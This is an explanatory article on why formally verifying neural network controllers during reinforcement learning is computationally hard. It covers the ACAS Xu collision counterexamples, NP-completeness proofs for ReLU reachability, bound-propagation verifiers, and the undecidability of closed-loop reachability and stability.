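# Why verifying neural network controllers during training is hard, and how repeated verification is avoided

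## Neural controllers, safety proofs and the training loop

A controller is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. A thermostat, for example, takes a temperature and switches a heater on or off. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, call this function a policy. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as short formulas, but they increasingly train neural networks instead when a good formula is hard to find. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes such controllers as now prevalent in aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots.

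A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights determine what the network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which always equals the larger of the two inputs. The second has different weights and maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 9) to 9.026, and the function it computes is hard to describe in words.

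The plant is the system under control. Engineers describe it with equations for how its state changes. In discrete time, the equation is next state = f(x, a), where x is the current state and a is the action. When a controller π chooses the action, the equation becomes next state = f(x, π(x)). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call this combination of plant and controller the closed-loop system. The state produced at each step is the input to the next.

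Reinforcement learning sets the controller's weights through a training loop. A program runs the controller, in a simulator or on the real machine, and records a cost for each step. It then estimates how small changes in the weights would alter the total cost, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the new controller. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) write this loop as a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₘ in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. Each policy is a different function, and the early ones are often bad. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary learning agent explores at random and executes undesired actions many times on its way to a high reward.

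### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu shows why the exact scope of a proof matters. It issues turn advice to unmanned aircraft and originally used a very large lookup table, which engineers later compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Most verification research on these networks has dealt with statements such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". Such a statement concerns the network alone, and it is true if, for every input in some range, a single execution of the network gives a permitted output.

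The system is meant to keep aircraft apart, which also depends on how fast the aircraft turns and what the network commands a second later. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They asked whether any sequence of one-second steps leads from a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart to a near mid-air collision, with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation.

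They tried to prove that no such sequence exists, but found collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network commanded a turn that brought it back. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, so sensor noise and pilot delay did not cause any of these failures.

### Why testing does not settle the worst case

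Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by simulation, running a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two settings. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. With the altitude gap closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. The proof attempt usually found a collision in under a minute. It later found one in the closing-altitude setting with the advised aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the highest speed in any simulated collision in that setting was 343.

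A directed search is a stronger test than uniform random sampling. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe starts with such a search, following gradients from many starting points towards a violation. But a search that finds no violation still leaves infinitely many states untested. Everett (2021) likewise notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that sampled trajectories can miss states the system can reach.

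For many uses a statistical assurance is enough. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee safety "with high probability" from learning through to operation, and most work on safe exploration aims at something similar. The argument for a stricter standard is that rare events can have severe consequences. Anderson and colleagues argue that in autonomous robotics an unsafe action can set off cascading failures, however improbable it was. A probabilistic guarantee also depends on how often each situation arises, which an adversary or a new operating area can change. A worst-case proof doesn't depend on those frequencies, but it needs explicit limits on what the plant can do.

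### What a verifier establishes

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set. It returns one of three verdicts: verified, falsified (with a counterexample) or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always verifies or falsifies the property. Soundness is essential, because a "verified" from an unsound verifier is no stronger evidence than a passed test. An incomplete verifier may fail to confirm that a safe controller is safe. In practice, users set a time limit, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit.

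A verification result also applies only to the system that the verifier analysed. Bak and Tran obtained a proof of safety in about 32 minutes for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to a version of the controller that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the network, and not to the original controller.

To reason about a closed loop, a verifier needs a worst-case model of the plant, which gives every next state considered possible for each state and action. The reachable set is the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. The verifier builds it step by step, collecting all possible successors of the starting states, then all successors of those, and so on. The loop is safe if the reachable set contains no unsafe state.

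The exact reachable set for a neural controller and a nonlinear plant is usually too hard to compute. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that contains the true one. If the box contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If the box overlaps the unsafe region, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the real system never reaches.

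A verifier that computes a system's states step by step can prove safety only for the steps it computes. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes closed-loop tools of this kind as fundamentally limited to finite horizons, because approximation errors compound from step to step. An inductive invariant removes this limit. It is a set of states that contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones and is never left once entered. Finding such a set proves safety for all time, and to show that the system never leaves it, the verifier only has to check a single step from the states in the set.

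### A worked example

A simple example is a plant whose state is a single number x. The next state is x + a + w, where a is the action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, with |w| at most 0.1. The state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. The initial state is in [−0.8, 0.8], and the controller is a = −0.5x, which moves the state halfway back to zero at every step. A network with two ReLU units can compute this function exactly, as −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

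With this controller, the next state is 0.5x + w. If |x| is at most 0.8, then |0.5x| is at most 0.4, and the disturbance w adds at most 0.1, so the next state lies within [−0.5, 0.5]. This range is inside [−0.8, 0.8], so a state that starts in [−0.8, 0.8] never leaves it. Because [−0.8, 0.8] also contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, it is an inductive invariant, and the loop is safe forever.

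The same plant shows that a property of the network alone need not guarantee safety. On [−0.8, 0.8] this controller's action never exceeds 0.4 in size, but the same is true of a = 0.5x, which pushes the state away from zero and takes x = 0.8 to at least 1.1 in one step. A network property does guarantee safety if we derive it from the plant. Here a sufficient condition is that x + a stays within [−0.7, 0.7] for every x in [−0.8, 0.8], since the disturbance can then carry the state no further than 0.8 from zero. *Vancomycert* cites VerSAILLE, a method that works on this principle. It derives a specification from a set of control actions already proved safe, and any network that meets the specification inherits a safety guarantee with no time limit.

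Over-approximation can make even this easy proof fail. Suppose a verifier first bounds the controller, finds that a lies in [−0.4, 0.4], and then adds the ranges of x, a and w. The result is [−1.3, 1.3], which includes unsafe states. The bound is sound but too loose to prove safety, because it allows for pairs such as x = 0.8 with a = 0.4 that the controller never produces. Everett identifies this separate treatment of controller and plant as a source of excessive conservatism. On a small benchmark with a two-dimensional state, a method that treated them separately had an over-approximation error of 654,556, measured as relative excess area. A method that analyzed them together had an error of 1,590 and took slightly less time.

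Another remedy is to split [−0.8, 0.8] into four pieces of width 0.4 and repeat the crude calculation on each. On [0.4, 0.8] the action lies between −0.4 and −0.2, so the next state lies in [−0.1, 0.7]. On [0, 0.4] the next state lies in [−0.3, 0.5]. The negative pieces mirror these two. All four results fall inside [−0.8, 0.8], so the proof succeeds. Two pieces would have been too few, because the crude bound for [0, 0.8] reaches 0.9. This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem into parts until the bounds on each part settle the question. Many modern verifiers recover completeness this way, but they may have to check a large number of parts.

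### From one proof to a sequence of controllers

The proof above covers one controller with one weight. If we write the controller as a = −kx, where k is the weight that training changes, the next state is (1 − k)x + w. The interval [−0.8, 0.8] remains an invariant as long as k lies between 0.125 and 1.875, so the proof still holds after an update from 0.5 to 0.6. At k = 0.1, the state can move from 0.8 to 0.82, and the old proof fails. The controller is still safe because the wider interval [−1, 1] is an invariant, but showing this requires a new proof. At k = 0.05, the controller is unsafe because four disturbances of 0.1 in a row can carry the state from 0.8 past 1.

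A line of algebra shows which updates are harmless when a controller has one weight, but nobody has such a formula for a network with thousands. The direct approach is to rerun the verifier after every update, which takes a lot of computation. Verifying even a single ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art techniques could not verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Verifiers have improved since, but in 2026 Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle for closed loops.

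How often one must verify depends on which controllers need a guarantee. The guarantee may cover only the final controller, πₘ, or every controller from π₀ to πₘ, in which case the initial controller must already be safe. If all training takes place in a simulator, crashes do no physical damage and a guarantee for πₘ may suffice, but on a physical machine each intermediate controller can do damage. Constrained Policy Optimization takes a safety cost into account as it learns, yet it committed an average of 673 safety violations per training run on a simulated cruise-control task in experiments by Anderson and colleagues. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation, and their survey excludes methods that only verify the learned policy.

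Researchers have tried to reduce the computation spent on repeated verification in four ways. Some leave the network unverified and add a safety monitor, which checks each proposed action at run time and switches to a simple verified fallback policy when the action could lead outside a set of states proved safe. REVEL, the algorithm of Anderson and colleagues, is an example. Some restrict the controller to a class of functions that a verifier can handle quickly, such as piecewise linear formulas. Others train without restriction and verify only the finished controller, so they have no safety guarantee during training. A fourth group tries to make each check of the network fast enough to run inside the training loop.

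## Why checking a single neural network is NP-complete

Verifying a closed loop includes a smaller problem, called the reachability problem, which concerns one pass through one network. The problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another set. In a safety check, the output inequalities describe the bad outputs, so the property holds if no such input exists, and any such input is a counterexample. "Reachability" here refers to the outputs of a single pass, not the states that a plant enters over time.

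For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. If the input lies in [−1, 1] and the bad outputs are those above 1.5, no input produces a bad output, since |x| never exceeds 1 on this range. A verifier has to derive that from the weights, by a method that also works when nobody recognises the function.

For ReLU networks in general, the reachability problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

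### Guessing which units are active

A ReLU unit is active when its input is zero or more, and inactive otherwise. Once we know which state it is in, we can describe it with linear constraints. An active unit gives output = input and input ≥ 0, while an inactive one gives output = 0 and input ≤ 0. If we fix the state of every unit, the question becomes a linear program, the problem of finding a point that satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

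The example network has two units and therefore four activation patterns:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four linear programs reaches 1.5, so the property holds. If one did, its pattern would be the short evidence that membership in NP requires, because solving that one linear program is enough to check it.

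This argument comes from Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Guy Katz and four co-authors had already claimed NP-completeness in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. Their evidence for a "yes" was an input, which can be checked by running it through the network. But the input's real numbers can have infinitely many digits, so the evidence might not be short. Guessing the pattern instead avoids this problem. It also closes the gap in the original proof, as Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that can be written with polynomially many digits, so every "yes" also has a short input as evidence.

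The definition of NP allows the right pattern to be guessed without a search, but a real computer has to search for it. Each unit whose sign is undetermined doubles the number of candidate patterns, so 64 such units allow 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine that solved a million linear programs per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

If the number of ReLU units has a fixed bound k, there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve. Since 2ᵏ is then a constant, Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability for these networks takes polynomial time. This is easy in practice for k = 10, which means at most 1,024 linear programs, but the result is of no practical use for k = 64.

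### Translating a logic problem into a network

To show that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a problem of established hardness into it. The usual choice here is 3SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true, where the formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Sälzer and Lange illustrate the translation with the formula

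(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small subnetworks, called gadgets, imitate the logical operators:

- NOT(x) = 1 − x. This turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and needs no ReLU.
- OR(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, and the gadget outputs 1.
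- AND adds up the outputs of the OR gadgets. With three clauses, the sum is 3 exactly when every clause is true.

With the assignment X₀ = 1, X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 0, the first and third clauses are true. All three terms in the second clause are 0, so its OR gadget outputs 0 and the sum is 2. Changing X₁ to 1 makes all three clauses true and raises the sum to 3, so the formula is satisfiable and the network can output 3.

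So far this works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. If every input is ½, then every negated input is also ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and each OR gadget outputs 1. The sum then reaches its target for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. Linear inequalities on the input cannot exclude this case, because any set of them that allows both 0 and 1 also allows every value in between.

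The translation needs a further gadget that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange use

BOOL(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½. BOOL(x) is this distance minus ½, so it is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. The network outputs the BOOL value of each input and the sum, and the output constraints require every BOOL value to be 0 and the sum to equal the number of clauses. An input meets these constraints if and only if it encodes an assignment that makes the formula true.

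For this formula, the network has 11 ReLU units, one for each of the three clauses and two for each of the four variables. In general, a formula with m clauses and n variables gives a network with m + 2n ReLU units, so the network is never much larger than the formula. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

The 2017 proof used the same plan with a different gadget, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant. Katz and colleagues claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, its output lies in [0, ε] only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that this is false. The output is 0 at x = 2ε, for example, and every x in [0, 1] passes the test. The input with ½ in every position therefore passes too, so the translation would make every formula appear satisfiable. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in a slightly different way in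 an extended version in 2021, and the theorem itself was never in serious doubt.

### Hardness for one hidden layer

One might hope that shallow networks escape. Sälzer and Lange showed that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. Their network computes

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where i runs over the variables, j runs over the clauses, and sⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j. The inputs lie in [0, 1], and the question is whether y can equal n/2. Each variable contributes at most ½ to the left-hand sum, and exactly ½ only at 0 or 1. On such inputs, each false clause subtracts 1. The output therefore reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

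The target for the formula above is 2. The assignment (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 2 − 1 = 1, the satisfying assignment (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 2, and the input (½, ½, ½, ½) gives 0.

The problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is either zero, any one fixed positive number or any one fixed negative number. It also stays NP-hard in pure ReLU networks in which no unit has more than two inputs. Sälzer and Lange conclude that a practically relevant class of networks with polynomial-time reachability is unlikely to exist. The one clear exception in their work is networks with very few ReLU units, which people don't usually want to train.

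### What hardness implies for trained controllers

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, any complete verifier will be slow on some family of networks as they grow. The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained controller belongs to such a family. The hard networks in the proof encode logic formulas in their weights, whereas a trained controller gets its weights from many small steps that reduce a training loss.

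One reason to expect controllers to be easier than the worst case is that many units may have a fixed sign on the inputs that matter. On [−1, 1], for example, ReLU(x + 2) is always active, so it equals x + 2. Only units whose sign can change count towards the exponent, and their number falls as the input region shrinks.

The other reason is that controllers often have only a few inputs, while the 3SAT translation needs one input per variable. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the input plane. With 64 units, these lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions, so almost none of the 2⁶⁴ conceivable activation patterns can occur. This bound does not apply to deeper networks, where the switching boundaries of later units bend wherever they cross those of earlier ones. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange still listed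 as an open question whether fixing the dimension, or some parameter other than the number of ReLU units, makes the general problem solvable in polynomial time.

A single counterexample shows that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every input. Bollig states that deciding whether a property of this kind holds for every input is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. Nobody knows a kind of short evidence that exists for every safe network. In a training loop, an unsafe controller may therefore fail its check quickly, while a safe one may need a long computation.

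The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Quantized networks, which store values in a few bits, are closer to what runs on a chip, and verifying them can be even harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. All of these results concern a single pass through the network, not a closed loop.

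### Smooth activation functions

Many controllers use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, instead of the ReLU. Tanh has no linear pieces, so guessing a pattern no longer leaves a linear program, and it isn't even clear that an exact algorithm exists for verifying these networks.

Isac and colleagues connected this question to a problem the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether an algorithm could still do so if the statements also used the exponential function, and the answer is still unknown. Such an algorithm would give an exact verifier for tanh networks, because y = tanh(t) is equivalent to (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) · y = eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ.

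They also proved a converse, but for a larger set of activation functions. It covers networks that may contain ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, these functions combine into a logarithm:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

A verifier for networks with NLReLU activations, which use a logarithm, would solve Tarski's problem. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the verifier could decide statements with products and exponentials. This proof depends on NLReLU. For networks that use only tanh, the result shows only that a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough to verify them.

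Much of this difficulty disappears if the verifier may be slightly wrong near the threshold. It then checks whether the output can reach −ε, for some small positive ε, rather than 0. With this tolerance, reachability is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, according to earlier work that Isac and colleagues cite. Engineers lose little by accepting the tolerance, since few would rely on a controller that meets its specification with no margin.

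### Computing bounds instead of exact values

Exact methods search through the activation patterns but are designed to avoid visiting all of them. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that combines a search over logical alternatives with a procedure for arithmetic constraints. If a partial pattern contradicts the constraints, the solver can discard all completions of that pattern at once. Another exact approach gives each ReLU unit a variable that is 0 if the unit is inactive and 1 if it is active, and passes the problem to an optimizer for mixed-integer programs. This encoding needs upper and lower bounds on each unit's input. Li and colleagues argue that such methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs).

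The alternative is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's values layer by layer. The simplest form computes an interval for each value separately. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], both ReLU inputs lie in [−1, 1], so both outputs lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes this. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover all inputs, so y ≤ 1.5 always holds. The split helps because neither unit's input changes sign within a half.

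### Linear relaxation

Intervals are loose here because they discard the link between the two units. Both read the same x, and one is large only when the other is zero. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, keeps this link by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If a unit's input v lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

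for every α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any permitted slope α gives a sound bound, so the verifier can choose the slope that works best. If the sign of v is fixed, the unit is already linear and there is no error.

On [−1, 1], these upper lines give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1. This bound is the exact maximum of y, and it proves the property without a split.

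In a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output. To find a lower bound on an output F, it first writes F as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line, and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is linear in the inputs of those units, which are weighted sums of the outputs one layer earlier. Repeating the substitution back to the first layer gives a bound of the form F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The signs of the coefficients in a determine which corner of a box minimizes a·x + b. If this minimum is positive, F is positive on the whole box.

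Each relaxation requires the limits l and u of its unit, which the verifier can compute by running the same procedure with that unit as the output. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one backward pass with that of an ordinary gradient calculation. The bounds are differentiable, so they can be part of a training loss.

Besides ReLU units, the procedure can include any operation that the verifier can enclose between linear functions, such as tanh, sine or a product. For a product xy with x ≥ p and y ≥ q, multiplying out (x − p)(y − q) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ qx + py − pq. A verifier can therefore treat the plant's equations and the controller as one function.

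The controller a = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), with next state x + a + w, shows the benefit of linear relaxation. Plain intervals needed four pieces to prove that the state stays in [−0.8, 0.8]. Linear relaxation uses the bounds ReLU(x) ≥ x and ReLU(−x) ≤ (0.8 − x)/2, which give x + a ≤ 0.25x + 0.2. On [−0.8, 0.8], x + a is therefore at most 0.4 and, by symmetry, at least −0.4. The disturbance w adds at most 0.1 in either direction, so a single calculation gives the exact range of the next state, [−0.5, 0.5].

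### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation can also be too loose. The network g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 0.5 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that g is at most 0.6 on [−1, 1]. The relaxation bounds ReLU(x) above by (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − ½) below by α(x − ½). The best slope, α = ¼, gives g ≤ 0.75, which is too weak to prove that g is at most 0.6.

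After a split at x = 0, both units are inactive on the left half and g is 0. On the right half, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and only the other unit still needs a relaxation. With α = ½, the bound becomes x − (x − ½) = 0.5, which proves the property even though that unit's sign is still undetermined.

A branch-and-bound verifier automates this. It keeps a list of boxes, computes a bound on each, removes the boxes on which the bound proves the property, and cuts each remaining box in two. The gap between a ReLU and its upper line shrinks with the box. For an input range of [−r, r], the gap is r/2 at its widest. Given enough time, repeated splitting therefore proves any property that holds with some margin, but a smaller margin generally requires smaller boxes.

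The choice of where to cut also affects how much computation verification takes. A simple rule is to halve the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the dimension with the largest product of side length and coefficient size in the linear bound. If the bound is 0.1x₁ + 3x₂ on a box with sides of 2 and 1, the products are 0.2 and 3, so the verifier cuts x₂ although x₁ has the longer side. This rule usually improves the bound faster than halving the longest side. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

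None of this removes the exponential worst case. Halving every side of a d-dimensional box produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes, which is 64 for a state with six numbers and more than a million for a state with twenty. Splitting the input therefore works far better for controllers that read a few measurements than for those that read camera images.

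## What feedback over time and repetition over training add to the cost

A controller runs its network at every time step, and each pass starts from a state that earlier passes helped to produce. One way to verify T steps exactly is to chain T copies of the controller and the plant into one function. If the plant is piecewise linear, this function is a ReLU network roughly T times as deep. A controller with ten ReLU units of undetermined sign has at most 1,024 activation patterns in a single pass. Over 20 steps, the chain has 200 such units and up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

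### How the number of steps changes the problem

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a loop with a very narrow network. Its state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, no layer has more than four units, and the output of each pass is the next state. They asked whether any state in a starting region reaches a target region within T steps. In a safety check, the target region contains the unsafe states. The difficulty depends on how the question states the limit T:

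| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T in unary (one mark per step) | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

In unary, a limit of one million steps takes a million marks, so an algorithm can spend time on every step and still count as polynomial. The problem then stays in the same complexity class as verifying a single pass. In binary, the same limit takes only 20 digits, and a polynomial-time algorithm would have to finish in time polynomial in that shorter length. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking the evidence may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while for NP-complete problems this is widely believed but unproven.

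Part of the jump from NP to NEXP comes from the notation, since writing the number of steps with fewer digits doesn't make them harder to verify. For a controller with a horizon of a few hundred steps, the unary result is the relevant one. In the third row, "undecidable" means that no algorithm, however long it runs, gives the right answer for every such loop.

### Loops that can run any program

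A construction in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows the reason for undecidability most clearly. The plant just takes the controller's output as its next state. The state consists of the current line number of a program and the values of two counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it (unless it is zero), or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, although very slowly.

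One pass through the network executes one line. For whole numbers p and n, the expression

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − n) − ReLU(n − p))

is 1 if p = n and 0 otherwise, so it can detect whether line n is the current one. To execute "add one" on line n, the network adds a to the counter and to the line number, which changes nothing when another line is current. For a jump, it can use ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if line n is current and the counter c is zero. The loop reaches the last line exactly if the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. This already holds for networks with three inputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and for a single starting state.

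For example, a program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. If reaching the program's last line counts as unsafe, the corresponding loop is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is true.

Showing that a loop is unsafe is easier than showing that it is safe. For a ReLU controller and a piecewise linear plant, a computer can work out exactly which states the loop can enter after each step, and it will eventually find any violation. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a wider class of plants. If the loop is safe, however, this search may never end.

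An inductive invariant would end the search for violations by proving the loop safe, but for any invariant format a computer can check, some safe loops have no invariant in that format. If every safe loop had one, a verifier could search for invariants and violations in parallel, and one of the searches would always finish, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

These counters can grow without limit, unlike the state of a physical machine, but the construction by Bournez and colleagues keeps every number between 0 and 1. It simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The network stores the tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 0.484375 in decimal. The first symbol is 0 if the number is between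 0.25 and 0.5, and 1 if it is between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network, whose output cannot jump as its input changes, tell them apart. To move on to the next symbol, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the first digit, which gives 0.9375 in this example.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain digits the encoding doesn't use, so they encode no tape, but a starting box still includes them. The input ½ caused the same difficulty in the 3SAT translation. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number in the state as a flag. It becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to zero. Every state in the target region has a flag of zero, so invalid starting states cannot reach it.

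The remaining idealization is unlimited precision. If a computer stores each of the four numbers in 64 bits, the loop has at most 2²⁵⁶ states, so the question is decidable in principle, though there are too many states to list in practice. Allowing a small tolerance removes much of the difficulty for a single pass through a sigmoid network, but not for the loop. Bournez and colleagues show that computing the loop's smallest output to within any fixed error below ¼ is also undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited.

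### Stability and smooth controllers

Engineers often want a loop to settle at a target as well as stay safe. A loop is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to the target and trajectories that start close to it stay close. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a loop has this property, even when the plant is linear and the controller is a ReLU network. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that stability is undecidable for linear systems whose values are cut off at −1 and 1. A ReLU network can compute this cut-off exactly, as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, so the theorem extends to loops with ReLU controllers.

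The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Korda also gives a method that searches for a polynomial one, and reports examples with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers. A successful search proves that the loop is stable, but a failed one is inconclusive because a polynomial of higher degree might work. Undecidability implies that no program can calculate in advance what degree would be enough.

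*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proved some positive results for smooth activation functions, but only for a single pass through the network. With one hidden layer of sigmoid units, an exact algorithm exists if every input lies in a given interval and certain exponentials of the biases and interval ends are rational numbers. The proof replaces e⁻ˣ with a new variable y, so that σ(2x), for example, becomes 1/(1 + y²), which contains no exponential.

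In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer appear in the exponents of the next, so this substitution fails. An exact algorithm still exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true, because that would settle Tarski's question about the exponential function.

None of these theorems is specifically about trained controllers. Bournez and colleagues caution that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. Their simulated tape depends on multiplying by 4 at every step, which drives nearby states apart, while a good controller usually brings them together. They believe that reachability within a step limit is easier for loops that never increase the distance between two states, but have not proved it.

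### How over-approximation errors accumulate

The plant alone can also make the problem undecidable. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that this happens with nonlinear plants whatever the controller is, so they compute an over-approximation.

In the ACAS Xu example, the intruder is first detected at 8,000 feet, and the analysis covers the next 20 seconds. The verifier starts with a box of possible positions and headings. For each second, it computes a box that contains every state the aircraft can reach, then works out which of the five turn advisories the network could give. Each possible advisory starts a new branch. If all five remained possible at every step, there would be 5²⁰ branches after 20 steps, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can merge branches to reduce that number, but the merged box has to be large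 enough to contain every state in the branches it replaces.

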